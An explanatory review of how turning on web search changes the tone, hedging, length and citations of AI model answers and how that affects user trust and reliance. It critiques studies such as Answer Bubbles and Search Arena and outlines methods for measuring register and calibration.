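# How turning on web search changes the way an AI model sounds, and how far users trust it

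## Background: search tools, register and the cues people use to judge credibility

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using only what it learned in training, which ended at some past date. Developers can also give the model a web search tool, as in ChatGPT and Gemini, so that it can look up newer information, such as last night's election result, before it answers. Search also tends to change how the answer sounds and looks, adding links, altering the layout and reducing the number of hedges (words such as "perhaps" or "may" that mark a claim as uncertain). Readers treat these features as signs of how reliable the answer is, and they can do so whether or not the facts have improved.

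Measuring that effect requires comparing the same model in two modes. In *search mode*, it can call a web search tool and put what it finds into its answer. In *closed-book mode*, it doesn't have the tool and answers from what it learned in training.

### What happens when a model searches

OpenAI's documentation for developers describes the sequence. The developer lists web search among the tools the model may use and sends in the user's question. The model then either answers straight away or produces a search call, usually with a query in it. So a model with search switched on has not necessarily searched, and anyone comparing the two modes needs to log which of the two happened. (The search models in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface run a search before every answer, which removes the ambiguity.)

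After a search call, the tool returns text from the pages it found. This text is added to the model's context, the text that each next word depends on. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, can then open a page, search within it, or run another web search. The developer can set the amount of page text to low, medium or high, but this doesn't guarantee a specific number of sources or citations.

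The model then writes its answer, which by default has links inside the text. Each link comes with a record of the page's address, its title and the part of the answer it applies to. OpenAI requires developers to make these links clearly visible and clickable for users. The model often consults more pages than it cites, and a separate list holds all of them. The record for each link doesn't show whether the page supports the sentence next to it. Someone has to check this property, called *citation support*, separately.

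In closed-book mode, the model answers without searching. It can still produce references, because it generates them like any other text, but nothing guarantees that they exist. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites a medical case study in which ChatGPT made up its sources.

In *deep research mode*, the model runs many searches, often drawing on hundreds of sources over several minutes, and writes a long cited report. In the short version of search, which OpenAI offers with non-reasoning models, the model sends the user's query to the search tool and passes along a response based on the top results, without planning. An average over "search answers" can therefore mix long reports with these quick responses.

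### Facts, evidence and manner

Linguists call this kind of shift a change of register. *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres* (Biber and Conrad, 2012) defines a register as a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation and has pervasive features that serve a function there. For example, a shipping forecast and a text message to a friend can both report rain, but in different registers.

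Function separates register from style, where the features come from taste. An answer based on web pages has a good reason to include "according to the ministry" because it can cite a ministry page. It has less reason to break three plain sentences into bullet points under a heading. Dropping "I think" falls somewhere in between. It is justified if the page settled the matter, but otherwise it makes the answer sound surer than it should.

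A search tool can change an answer's facts, the evidence it shows for them, and its style, meaning its wording, formality, hedging and layout. In real products these tend to change together, which makes them easy to confuse. In the following invented example, no answer shows any evidence. Someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1932.

| | Conversational manner | Reference manner |
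|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | I think the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but you may want to check that. | Opening year: 1932. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. |
| Wrong fact | I think the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934, but you may want to check that. | Opening year: 1934. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934. |

A reader who doesn't know the date and won't look it up can judge only by the manner, which is the same in both rows. The right-hand column has more *assurance*, meaning that it sounds more certain, whether or not it is accurate. This helps the reader when the date is correct (1932) but hurts when it is wrong (1934). Hedging casts useful doubt on the wrong date, but also needless doubt on the correct one. Neither manner is inherently more honest. It would help readers if the model sounded more certain when it was more likely to be right. This is the idea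 behind *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

If the answer in the bottom right-hand cell had a link, it might lead to a real page about the bridge that gives the year as 1932, or gives no year at all. The citation wouldn't support the answer, but it would look exactly like one that did until somebody opened it. A link is evidence only for readers who follow it, and is otherwise just part of the answer's manner. Kim and colleagues note that users might click through and catch the mistake, or might treat the presence of sources as a sign of credibility and defer to the system.

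### Why people judge by cues

Long before chatbots, researchers studied how readers decide what to believe on a screen. *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) explains that researchers in communication and psychology usually treat credibility as something a reader perceives, not a property of the text. Two people can therefore judge the same page differently without either misreading it. A *credibility cue* is any feature of a message that people use, instead of checking its content, to judge whether to believe it.

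People rely on cues because checking takes time and effort, and most questions don't seem worth much of either. Economists call this bounded rationality. People don't have time to check every claim, so they stop when an answer seems good enough. In the studies that Metzger and Flanagin review, internet users reported verifying what they found only "rarely" to "occasionally", and then by whichever method took the least work. Chatbots don't seem to have changed this habit. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey in which 66 percent of employees relied on model output without verifying it.

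For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues had 2,684 people each judge the credibility of two live websites on a similar topic, then sorted their written comments. The look of the design came up in 46.1 percent of comments, more than anything else, followed by the structure and focus of the information. People could only comment on what they noticed and could put into words, so the comments are weak evidence of what actually influenced their judgments.

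In *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (2003), the psychologist BJ Fogg argued that a feature affects credibility only if the user notices it (prominence) and then makes a judgment about it (interpretation). Fogg multiplied the two, so if either is zero the feature has no effect. Users repeat this process several times, mostly without being aware of it, until they are satisfied or run out of time. How much they notice depends most on how much they care about the question.

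The theory is strongest in explaining why two studies from 2002 contradicted each other. In one, researchers telephoned people and asked how a site's privacy policy would affect its credibility, and people rated it as important. In the other, people visited real sites, and the policy had virtually no effect. Fogg's explanation is that the callers drew attention to a policy that people would otherwise almost never have noticed. Surveys that ask chatbot users whether citations matter to them have the same problem. Prominence also matters for OpenAI's rule about visible, clickable links, because the rule makes citations more noticeable whatever their quality. The theory is weaker on how people interpret what they notice. One person may see a link as proof and another may see it as something to check, and Fogg names the likely influences (assumptions, knowledge, context) but doesn't predict which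 interpretation a person will choose.

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) proposes a way that the capabilities of a digital medium affect how credible people find its content. The name stands for four of these capabilities: modality (text, sound, pictures), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each can convey a cue that triggers a heuristic (a rule of thumb already in memory), which leads to a judgment about the content's quality and so about its credibility. For example, a long message can trigger the rule "length implies strength" before the reader has weighed the argument, and an official name can trigger the rule that authorities are believable. For a rule to operate, the cue has to be present at the moment of decision, and the rule has to come easily to mind and be relevant to the task.

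Under one of Sundar's rules, the "machine heuristic", people assume that a machine selects objectively because it has no ideology. Sundar uses it to explain an earlier experiment, in which Sundar and Nass gave people identical online news stories and told them that different parties had selected them. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. A chatbot that displays the pages it consulted could plausibly benefit from the same assumption, but Sundar was writing about young people and websites, so the effect needs to be tested separately for chatbots.

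The weakness of the MAIN model is that it has enough heuristics to explain opposite results. Users may be impressed by a new feature because it is novel, or distrust it because it seems like bells and whistles. The model has a heuristic for each reaction, so it is more useful for generating hypotheses than for ruling them out.

*Making sense of credibility on the Web* (Metzger, 2007) proposes a dual-processing model in which motivation and ability affect whether people rely on cues to judge credibility. Someone choosing a medical treatment, with the skill and time to compare sources, will tend to evaluate them analytically, while someone looking up a band will glance at the page and go with a gut feeling. In a later survey of 3,991 American adults, people reported using both approaches, double-checking facts and also making quick intuitive decisions.

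Metzger and Flanagin list six shortcuts identified in further research. People favor names they recognize (reputation), believe what others believe (endorsement), accept what a second independent source repeats (consistency), prefer what they already think (self-confirmation), mark a site down for typos or other surprises (expectancy violation), and distrust anyone who seems to be selling something (persuasive intent). Consistency deserves the most attention in search mode because an answer with five links looks like five independent sources in agreement, even when all five pages copied the same press release.

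Metzger and Flanagin note growing evidence that shortcuts for judging credibility can work as well as more laborious methods. They also draw on signaling theory, which holds that a signal is most reliable when it is hard to fake or takes a lot of effort to mimic. Writing clear prose with references used to take a person some effort, part of which went into finding things out. A language model can write in the style of a reference work with about the same amount of computation whether its facts are right or wrong. Citations in search mode are a harder case because they usually link to real pages, and how much they still indicate about credibility would have to be measured.

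### Trust, reliance and overreliance

People's actions can differ from their beliefs, and the terms for each come from research on autopilots and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with accidents such as that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

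Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior. Beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether a person acts on that intention. For chatbots, *trust* is then a user's reported belief that an answer or system is reliable, and *reliance* is acting on an answer, for example by adopting it as one's own. *Overreliance* is reliance on an answer that is wrong. A trust questionnaire alone can miss changes in reliance. When Kim and colleagues added clickable sources to a model's responses, participants thought the answers were better justified, yet adopted fewer of the wrong ones.

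Lee and See judge trust by whether it matches what the system can do, not by how much of it there is. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it leads people to reject help they could have used. They call this match calibration, but they apply the term to the user's attitude, whereas calibration in a language model concerns the confidence its answers express.

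Two of their distinctions apply well to search mode. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A user who trusts well-supported and badly supported search answers equally has poor resolution, even if their average trust is about right. Functional specificity is the degree to which users trust particular functions or modes separately, rather than the system as a whole. A user with high specificity might trust search mode more than closed-book mode for this week's exchange rate, but no more for a logic puzzle.

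Some people try to adjust their trust to what is at stake. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and one put their trust at 100 percent where a mistake would be harmless and at 70 to 80 percent where the answer had to be correct. The sample was recruited through university channels, LinkedIn and email, so it can't show how common this is. Lee and See have in mind a different adjustment, based on how likely an error is. Users usually know how much an error would matter, but they can't see how likely it is, so they judge that from the manner of the answer.

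If users trust a model more in search mode, the practical question is how much more often it is right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in closed-book mode and 80 in search mode, while users adopt 70 of its closed-book answers and 95 of its search answers. Reliance has risen by 25 answers and correctness by 10, and at least 15 of the adopted search answers are wrong. Even if users adopted exactly 80 search answers, those could be the 80 right ones, or 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to know whether each answer was right and whether the user adopted it.

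## Measuring how tone and formatting change when search is turned on

Few people have carefully counted how a model's answers to the same questions differ with and without search. Within a single model, search reduced hedges per word by 40 percent, though the number of hedges in each answer may hardly have changed. The best-known figure, a reduction of up to 60 percent, compares one company's model with another's.

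### Setting up the comparison

The two conditions should differ only in whether search is on, with the same model version, instructions, sampling settings and questions. Tone changes between model versions even without search. On the politeness scale of *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that scores personality traits in model answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.47 relative to GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro scores −0.18. A researcher who compared the older Gemini without search to the newer one with search would find a large drop in politeness and could easily mistake it for an effect of search.

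Several settings often change at once in real products. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), an audit of health answers, tested GPT-5.3 Instant without reasoning or tools, and GPT-5.4 Thinking with high reasoning effort and web search, to match what ChatGPT users get. This is a sensible way to study the products, but a difference in tone between the two could come from the model, the reasoning or the search.

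Models also differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four recent models that could each decide whether to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Suppose searching reduced hedging by 40 percent in every model, and all prompts drew equal hedging without search. Average hedging across the 1,000 prompts would then fall by about 6 percent for GPT-5.3-chat and 33 percent for Claude. These averages would differ only because GPT-5.3-chat searches less often, but a reader might conclude that search barely affects its tone.

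Comparing the answers in one product's logs that involved a search with those that didn't fails to isolate the effect of search, because the two groups answer different questions. Amani and colleagues found that on the prompts GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching, its answers averaged 3.97 out of 5 for factuality, as rated by another model. When they disabled search and reran the 140 prompts on which it had searched, the average was 2.81. Neither set of answers used search, so the gap must come from the questions. The model searches on the questions that are harder for it, and those probably attract more hedging too. Rerunning the same prompts with search disabled, as Amani and colleagues did, removes this problem.

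Another option is to force a search on every question. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, did this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on 1,000 questions based on posts in Reddit's advice and support communities. When search was optional, GPT-4o-mini had searched on 3.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5 on 20 percent. Forcing a search gives the cleanest contrast, but much of that contrast comes from questions on which the model would never have searched for a real user. The best design has three conditions: no search tool, optional search and forced search.

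Each question also needs several runs. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero to minimize variation in its answers. This helps less in search mode, because the tool can return different pages each time. Goyal and colleagues submitted 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, three times, with about five hours between runs. For questions from large communities, 41.8 percent of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts. The answers were nearly identical in 89.6 percent of those pairs, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs where the posts differed. For questions from smaller communities, only 24.6 percent of pairs retrieved identical posts.

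Reddit Answers searches a single site, so those percentages may not apply to web search, but there is no obvious reason why the mechanism wouldn't. A researcher who runs each question only once can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of the particular pages the search happened to return.

The analysis should then compare answers question by question. For each question, the researcher averages the runs in each mode and subtracts the closed-book average from the search average. The mean of these differences is the effect of search, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Subtracting within each question removes the variation between questions, which is usually much larger than the difference between modes. For example, "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" gets a short, sure answer with or without the web, while "Is fasting safe?"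 gets a long, cautious one. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 800 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference one-tenth the size of the differences' standard deviation. For an average difference three-tenths that size, 90 questions are enough.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) gives a small example of the paired approach, testing four models on matched estimation questions with search on and off. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones outweigh the others. The experiment measured the error of the models' estimates, but the same test works on counts of hedges. Running the whole analysis on two batches of closed-book answers would check the method, since any difference found there would point to a fault in it.

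### What to count

No single number captures tone, so a researcher has to count several features, and each has its own trap.

| Feature | What to count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words of prose | Link text adds words unless someone removes it first |
| Hedges | Words such as "perhaps" and "may", both per answer and per 100 words | The rate per 100 words falls when an answer gets longer |
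| Certainty words | Words such as "always" and "definitely" | Plain statements can sound certain without them |
| Formality, politeness | Scores from a classifier trained on labeled text | Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable |
| Headings, lists, bold | The formatting symbols in the raw text | They are gone if someone cleans the text first |
| Citations | Links per answer, and the share of answers with any | A count doesn't show whether the pages support the claims |

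*Challenges of Auditing* measures formatting first, then removes Markdown, the symbols that models write to produce headings, bold text and lists, so that length and readability scores reflect only the prose. For answers with web search, it also separates the citation formatting from the prose and keeps the links for a separate analysis. Otherwise, citations would inflate the measured length of search answers, and long web addresses would raise their average word length.

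The same audit found that, with GPT-5.4, the ChatGPT website showed a short preamble about the model's intended approach before each final answer, but the developer interface didn't. Researchers studying users' experience should count the preamble because users see it, while those studying only the answer should leave it out. Both should report their choice.

Hedges are the hardest feature to measure. Most studies use a word list, usually from a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which reports the share of an answer's words that fall into a category such as "tentative". Because the list ignores context, it counts "may" the same way in "the bridge may be closed" and "visitors may park here", though only the first is uncertain. It can also miss a caveat in ordinary words, such as "I couldn't find a reliable figure for this year". Researchers should read a sample of answers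 by hand to find out how often each mistake happens, and whether it is more common with search on or off.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose a closed-book answer is "The festival probably began in 1974." In search mode, the model writes the same sentence and adds, "It takes place each August in the old harbor and draws visitors from across the region." Both answers contain one hedge, but the rate falls by 73 percent, from one word in 6 to one in 22, even though the model states the date no more confidently. Counting hedges per answer avoids this problem but can miss a real change. If the model dropped "probably" and added "perhaps the oldest in the region", the count would stay at one even though the date was now stated as fact. The most informative measure is the share of claims that carry a hedge, with a separate score for the claim that answers the question. It also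 takes the most work, because a person or another model has to split every answer into claims.

A researcher who reports only the balance between certainty words and hedges will miss most of what makes an answer sound sure, because most assurance comes from statements that contain neither. "Opening year: 1932" has no certainty words, but it sounds surer than "I'm definitely fairly confident it was 1932". A fall in certainty words is therefore not evidence that answers have become less assured.

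### Training a classifier to tell the modes apart

A classifier can pick up differences that feature counts miss because nobody thought to count them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to several models, trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer, and tested it on unseen answers. When the models were ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, the classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

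The same method would work with two labels, search mode and closed-book mode. Random guessing would then be right 50 percent of the time, and accuracy close to that on unseen answers would mean the two modes sound much the same. Nobody appears to have published such a test yet.

Training a classifier to identify search answers would require some precautions that Sun and colleagues had less reason to take. Links and phrases that refer to them should be removed, because a classifier that can see links will identify search answers almost perfectly without measuring tone. Search answers also contain newer dates, names and figures, which should be masked so that the classifier doesn't rely on them instead of the writing style. All the answers to one question should go into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier could do well by memorizing the question.

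The researcher can then remove one kind of information at a time and measure how far accuracy drops. Sun and colleagues did this with four smaller open models, which their classifier told apart 96.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell only to 93.0 percent when they asked the models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4 percent when they asked for plain text without lists or bold. Shuffling the words of each answer also made little difference, so the classifier relied mostly on which words the models chose. The same test could be run on a classifier that tells answers written with search from those written without it. A large drop in accuracy after removing lists would mean that search mainly changes layout, while high accuracy even after shuffling would mean that it changes vocabulary.

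Sun and colleagues also provide a baseline. They had one model answer under different sampling settings and trained a classifier to tell the settings apart. Its accuracy was between 50.0 and 59.6 percent in the two-way tests. A classifier that distinguished search-on from search-off answers with 58 percent accuracy would therefore have found a difference no larger than a change of sampling method can produce.

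A high score shows that the modes are easy to tell apart, but not in which direction they differ or whether a reader would care. If a model began every search answer with "Based on recent reports", the classifier could score perfectly even if nothing else had changed. The feature counts are still needed to explain the score.

### GPT-4o-mini with and without search

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tone with search on and off. It used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 from each of 11 topics such as music, science and religion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question once without a search tool and once with one. The researchers also collected Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above its search results, for every question that produced one.

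According to the paper's appendix, the prompt in both modes described the model as a helpful assistant that gives accurate and concise answers. In search mode, one more sentence said that it could use the web search tool. The prompts were otherwise identical, and the temperature was zero in both modes. The comparison therefore changes both the tool and a sentence of the prompt, but that sentence alone seems unlikely to make answers much longer or less hedged. The model also used the web in search mode, where 97 percent of its answers cited at least one page, with an average of 3.2 citations.

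The table shows the main averages. Each word category is measured as a share of all the words in an answer. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) is the difference between the two GPT-4o-mini averages divided by the typical spread among answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Feature | Closed-book GPT-4o-mini | Search GPT-4o-mini | Effect size | Google AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
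| Words per answer | 87 | 140 | 0.65 | 83 |
| Words per sentence | 16.3 | 18.0 | 0.17 | 11.4 |
| Tentative words | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| Certainty words | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| Insight words ("think", "know") | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| Positive emotion words | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Formality (0 to 1) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Politeness (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

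With search on, GPT-4o-mini's answers were 61 percent longer, although it was told to be concise in both modes. The share of tentative words fell by 40 percent, and the answers became less polite. Formality hardly changed, perhaps because answers without search already scored 0.93 out of 1 and had little room to rise. Emotional language stayed about the same. The changes in length and politeness fit the popular idea that search makes a chatbot sound like a reference work better than the formality result does.

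None of these shifts is large compared with the variation among answers. If each feature had a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both modes, a classifier that used only length would correctly identify whether search was on about 63 percent of the time, and one that used only tentative words would do so about 59 percent of the time. A classifier that combined features could do much better, and there may be other differences that Huang and colleagues didn't measure. They didn't count headings or lists, so their results can't show whether search changes layout.

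Almost every difference in their results is statistically significant, but with 11,000 answers per mode, even tiny differences can be. Causal words such as "because" made up about 1.8% of the text in both modes, and the difference was still significant at the strictest level, with an effect size of 0.02. The tests also treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both sets answer the same questions. This doesn't bias the averages, but a paired analysis would show whether most answers lost a little hedging or a few lost a lot. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the search answers would vary with a different set of pages.

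The questions come from a collection Google assembled around 2018. Many of the answers were probably in GPT-4o-mini's training data, so it had less reason to hedge without search than it would on questions about last week's news. Search could reduce hedging more on questions about recent events.

### How much did hedging really fall?

Huang and colleagues summarize their finding as a reduction in hedging of up to 60 percent, with confidence language preserved, but both claims need qualifying.

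Only the 40 percent fall comes from comparing a model with itself. The 60 percent figure is the gap between closed-book GPT-4o-mini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a Gemini model writes at the top of a results page. These two systems differ in company, model, instructions and purpose as well as in search. AI Overviews might contain few hedges simply because Google designed them to be short.

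The figure is doubtful even as a description of Google. Google produced an overview for only 57.8 percent of the questions, but Huang and colleagues describe their language analysis as covering 33,000 answers, which would be 11,000 from each of the three systems. They don't explain how they handled the missing overviews. If they counted them as zeros, the real overviews would have averaged about 144 words, not 83, and about 0.017 tentative words per word of text (0.010 divided by 0.578). The fall in tentative words would then be about 31 percent.

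Two other results also suggest that something like this happened. The overviews differed most from GPT-4o-mini's search answers on technology and travel, where Google produced an overview for only 32 percent of questions. Hedging in the two systems was almost the same on business, history and education, where Google produced one for 74 to 84 percent. The researchers also split a sample of answers into single facts and found 15.4 per overview and 16.0 per search answer, which is surprisingly close if the overviews were 40 percent shorter. These results aren't proof, because Google's overviews may just be denser and topics differ for many reasons. Rerunning the analysis on only the questions that had an overview would settle the matter. Huang and colleagues did this for a different comparison, of how evenly the summaries draw on their sources, and the gap between the systems was no longer significant.

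The 40 percent fall has a different problem. As in the festival example, the rate may have fallen mainly because the answers got longer. Multiplying average length by average rate gives about 2.2 tentative words in a closed-book answer (87 × 0.025) and 2.1 in a search answer (140 × 0.015). By that estimate, search answers had nearly as many tentative words, spread over 53 more words of text. The estimate is rough, because the product of two averages isn't the average of the products. If longer answers tend to have higher rates, the true counts are higher, and the error could differ between the modes. The individual answers would be enough to calculate the exact numbers.

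Some of the extra length may come from links. Huang and colleagues don't mention removing them from search answers before counting words. If link text was counted, it would have made the search answers longer, lowered the rate of every word category and raised the average word length. Average word length did rise, from 5.07 to 5.25 characters, but more formal vocabulary could also have caused that.

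Dilution still matters to a reader. Someone who reads two hedges in 140 words meets more unhedged statements than someone who reads two hedges in 87 words, and may come away with a stronger impression of authority. But that is a different finding from the one in the headline. A developer would fix a model that stops hedging when it finds a source, which is a change in how it expresses uncertainty, differently from one that just writes more by adding three sentences of background.

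Certainty words also fell, by 30 percent within GPT-4o-mini and by 50 percent in the Google comparison. Huang and colleagues base their claim on the ratio of certainty words to tentative words, which rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but only because tentative words fell faster. The number of certainty words per answer barely changed, going from about 0.9 to 1.0.

Huang and colleagues also ran the questions through Perplexity's search service with a Grok model, and its answers hedged far more than the other search answers. Tentative words made up 2.2% of the text, or about four per answer at an average length of 190 words. That is nearly the closed-book GPT-4o-mini rate. There was no Grok run without search, so the result can't show how search changes Grok's answers, but it does show that answers based on web pages can hedge often.

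The evidence supports only a modest claim about one small model. With search, GPT-4o-mini wrote longer and somewhat less polite answers, and hedged less often. It is still unclear whether it expressed less doubt about what the user had asked.

### Gemini with and without search

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) compared a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search. The researchers ran the comparison in Text Arena, the general chat section of a public website where people type in any request, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the one they prefer. They turned off inline citations in the search version so that links couldn't sway the votes. The study is therefore a rare test of how search changes the text of an answer when the most obvious credibility cue is missing.

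Users showed no clear preference. Of 544 votes, 143 went to the search version, 156 went to the closed-book version, and 245 were ties. The reported p-value of 0.244 matches a one-sided test that excludes ties; a two-sided test would give about 0.49. Some of the ties may come from requests that didn't require a search.

Users' preferences varied with the kind of request. They favored the search version on factual lookups (p = 0.012) and leaned toward the version without search on text processing, such as summarizing or translating (p = 0.077). If these p-values are also one-sided, the two-sided values would be about 0.02 and 0.15, and only the first result would look solid. Because each vote reflects everything a user liked about a response, the preference for search on factual questions could come from better facts, a better manner or both.

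Miroyan and colleagues then looked for differences in the answers themselves. They had GPT-4.1 read small batches of answers and propose features that distinguished one side's answers from the other's. A second model reduced the proposals to five, and a third checked each answer for each feature. They repeated this in Search Arena, the section of the site where users expect web search. The comparison there was between closed-book Gemini and search models from several companies, so it doesn't show how a single model's answers differ with and without search.

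| Comparison | Kind of request | Feature | With search | Without search | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | Factual lookup | Exact dates, figures or specifications | 53.8% | 41% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | Combining information | Precise data, names and technical terms | 80.1% | 61.9% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | Text processing | Headings or lists | 56.4% | 74.4% | 0.10 |
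| Search models with closed-book Gemini | Factual lookup | Background before the answer | 83.3% | 72.2% | 0.26 |
| Search models with closed-book Gemini | Combining information | Stated limits or uncertainties | 71.7% | 52.2% | 0.05 |

In the rows comparing Gemini with and without search, the version without search used more headings and lists for text processing. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why users leaned toward it. The result doesn't support the assumption that search makes answers more heavily formatted, but it is only weak evidence against it.

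In the last row, search answers were more likely to state limitations, uncertainties or caveats (71.7 percent against 52.2 percent), which points the opposite way from *Answer Bubbles*. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the search answers came from other models, some of which may add caveats whether or not they search, and because the measures differ. "The sources disagree on the date" would count as a stated uncertainty but might contain no word from LIWC's tentative list, so an answer can use fewer words like "perhaps" and still be more explicit about what it doesn't know.

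The questions also differed. Search Arena prompts averaged 57 words, spanned about 70 languages and often asked for analysis or advice, while the questions in *Answer Bubbles* averaged nine words. The row on uncertainties covers only requests to combine information from several sources, which leave more room for uncertainty than a request for a single date.

All five results are fragile. The percentages and p-values are consistent with a few dozen answers in each group (71.7 and 52.2 percent would be 33 and 24 answers out of 46), so these tests could detect only large differences. The researchers also chose the features by looking for contrasts, and a p-value of 0.05 is much weaker evidence for a feature picked as the most promising of many than for one chosen in advance. The results suggest good hypotheses for a larger study, especially about caveats and lists, but they don't establish much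 yet.

### Newer models

Both on/off comparisons used models that are now old. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat that measures tone or layout in a 2026 model. Amani and colleagues ran the same prompts on 2026 models with the search tool on and off, but they scored factuality, completeness and relevance. The estimation experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* included GPT-5.2 but measured only accuracy.

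The closest newer evidence on register comes from Goyal and colleagues, who scored the forced-search answers of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to the same 1,000 advice questions. GPT-4o-mini's answers were more formal than the Reddit comments used for comparison (0.90 against 0.65), while GPT-5's were less formal (0.54). Hedging made up 0.040 of the words in the comments, 0.032 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.041 in GPT-5's. Both models used fewer certainty words than the Reddit users did. Without closed-book answers for comparison, these differences can't be attributed to search. But they make it risky to assume that search affects the tone of later models, even from the same company, as it did GPT-4o-mini's.

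The type of question seems to affect hedging at least as much as search does. With search on, GPT-4o-mini's hedging rate was 0.032 on these advice questions and 0.015 on the Google questions in *Answer Bubbles*. That gap is larger than the gap between search and closed-book mode within *Answer Bubbles*, although the instructions and exact measures may have differed between the two sets of questions. If users started asking more factual questions after a product added search, average hedging would fall even if search had no effect on tone.

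It might be possible to repeat the measurement with existing answers. Goyal and colleagues collected one set of answers with search forced and another with search optional. When search was optional, GPT-4o-mini answered more than 960 of the 1,000 questions without searching, and GPT-5 answered about 800 without it. Comparing these answers with the forced-search answers to the same questions would test how search changes each model's register, though only on questions where the model chose not to search. Amani and colleagues have answers to prompts on which four 2026 models did choose to search, each paired with a second answer from the same model with the tool disabled.

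## Checking whether the added assurance is earned

When a model hedges less with search on, as GPT-4o-mini did, its added confidence may be justified by more accurate answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without search and sounds about 60 percent sure. With search, it answers 85 correctly and sounds about 85 percent sure. It should hedge less in this case, because more hedging would cast needless doubt on good answers. If it sounded 95 percent sure, it would be overconfident by 10 points, and if it still sounded 60 percent sure, it would be underconfident. Counting hedges can't distinguish these cases, because the count depends only on how the answers sound.

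### Scoring correctness, assurance and citations separately

The check needs three scores for each answer, because one overall grade for quality would mix them up.

To measure correctness, a grader compares each answer with a key. The grader should see only the claim that answers the question, without hedges, links or layout, because these can make an answer seem more or less credible to graders too. The key also needs a date. If a company replaced its chief executive last week, a correct search answer may not match last month's key. The results should give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, where the model doesn't commit to an answer. Counting abstentions as errors penalizes whichever mode abstains more, and leaving them out hides how many questions went unanswered.

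Researchers can measure assurance by asking the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, or by having people or another model rate how sure the text sounds. A stated number is easy to compare with accuracy, but users of ordinary products never see it, and a model can put 0.7 next to a sentence with no hedge. A rating of the text is closer to what readers experience, but "4 out of 5" isn't a probability, so researchers can't subtract accuracy from it. Most of the studies below use stated confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about tone.

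To measure citation support, an evaluator splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the pages cited for it. Answers written without search usually have no working links, so this score is mostly useful for comparing search systems with one another.

The researcher can then subtract accuracy from average confidence in each mode. If the gap is no larger with search, the extra assurance is earned on average. Wrong answers need a separate check, because assurance does harm there, and the average gap can shrink even as the model states wrong answers more confidently.

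### Three calibration measures

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five and gets four right, and 0.6 for the other five and gets two right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, follow the usual practice of using ten groups, or bins. If bin *b* holds *n* of the *N* answers, then

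ECE = sum over bins of (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy in *b* − average confidence in *b*|.

In the example, this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

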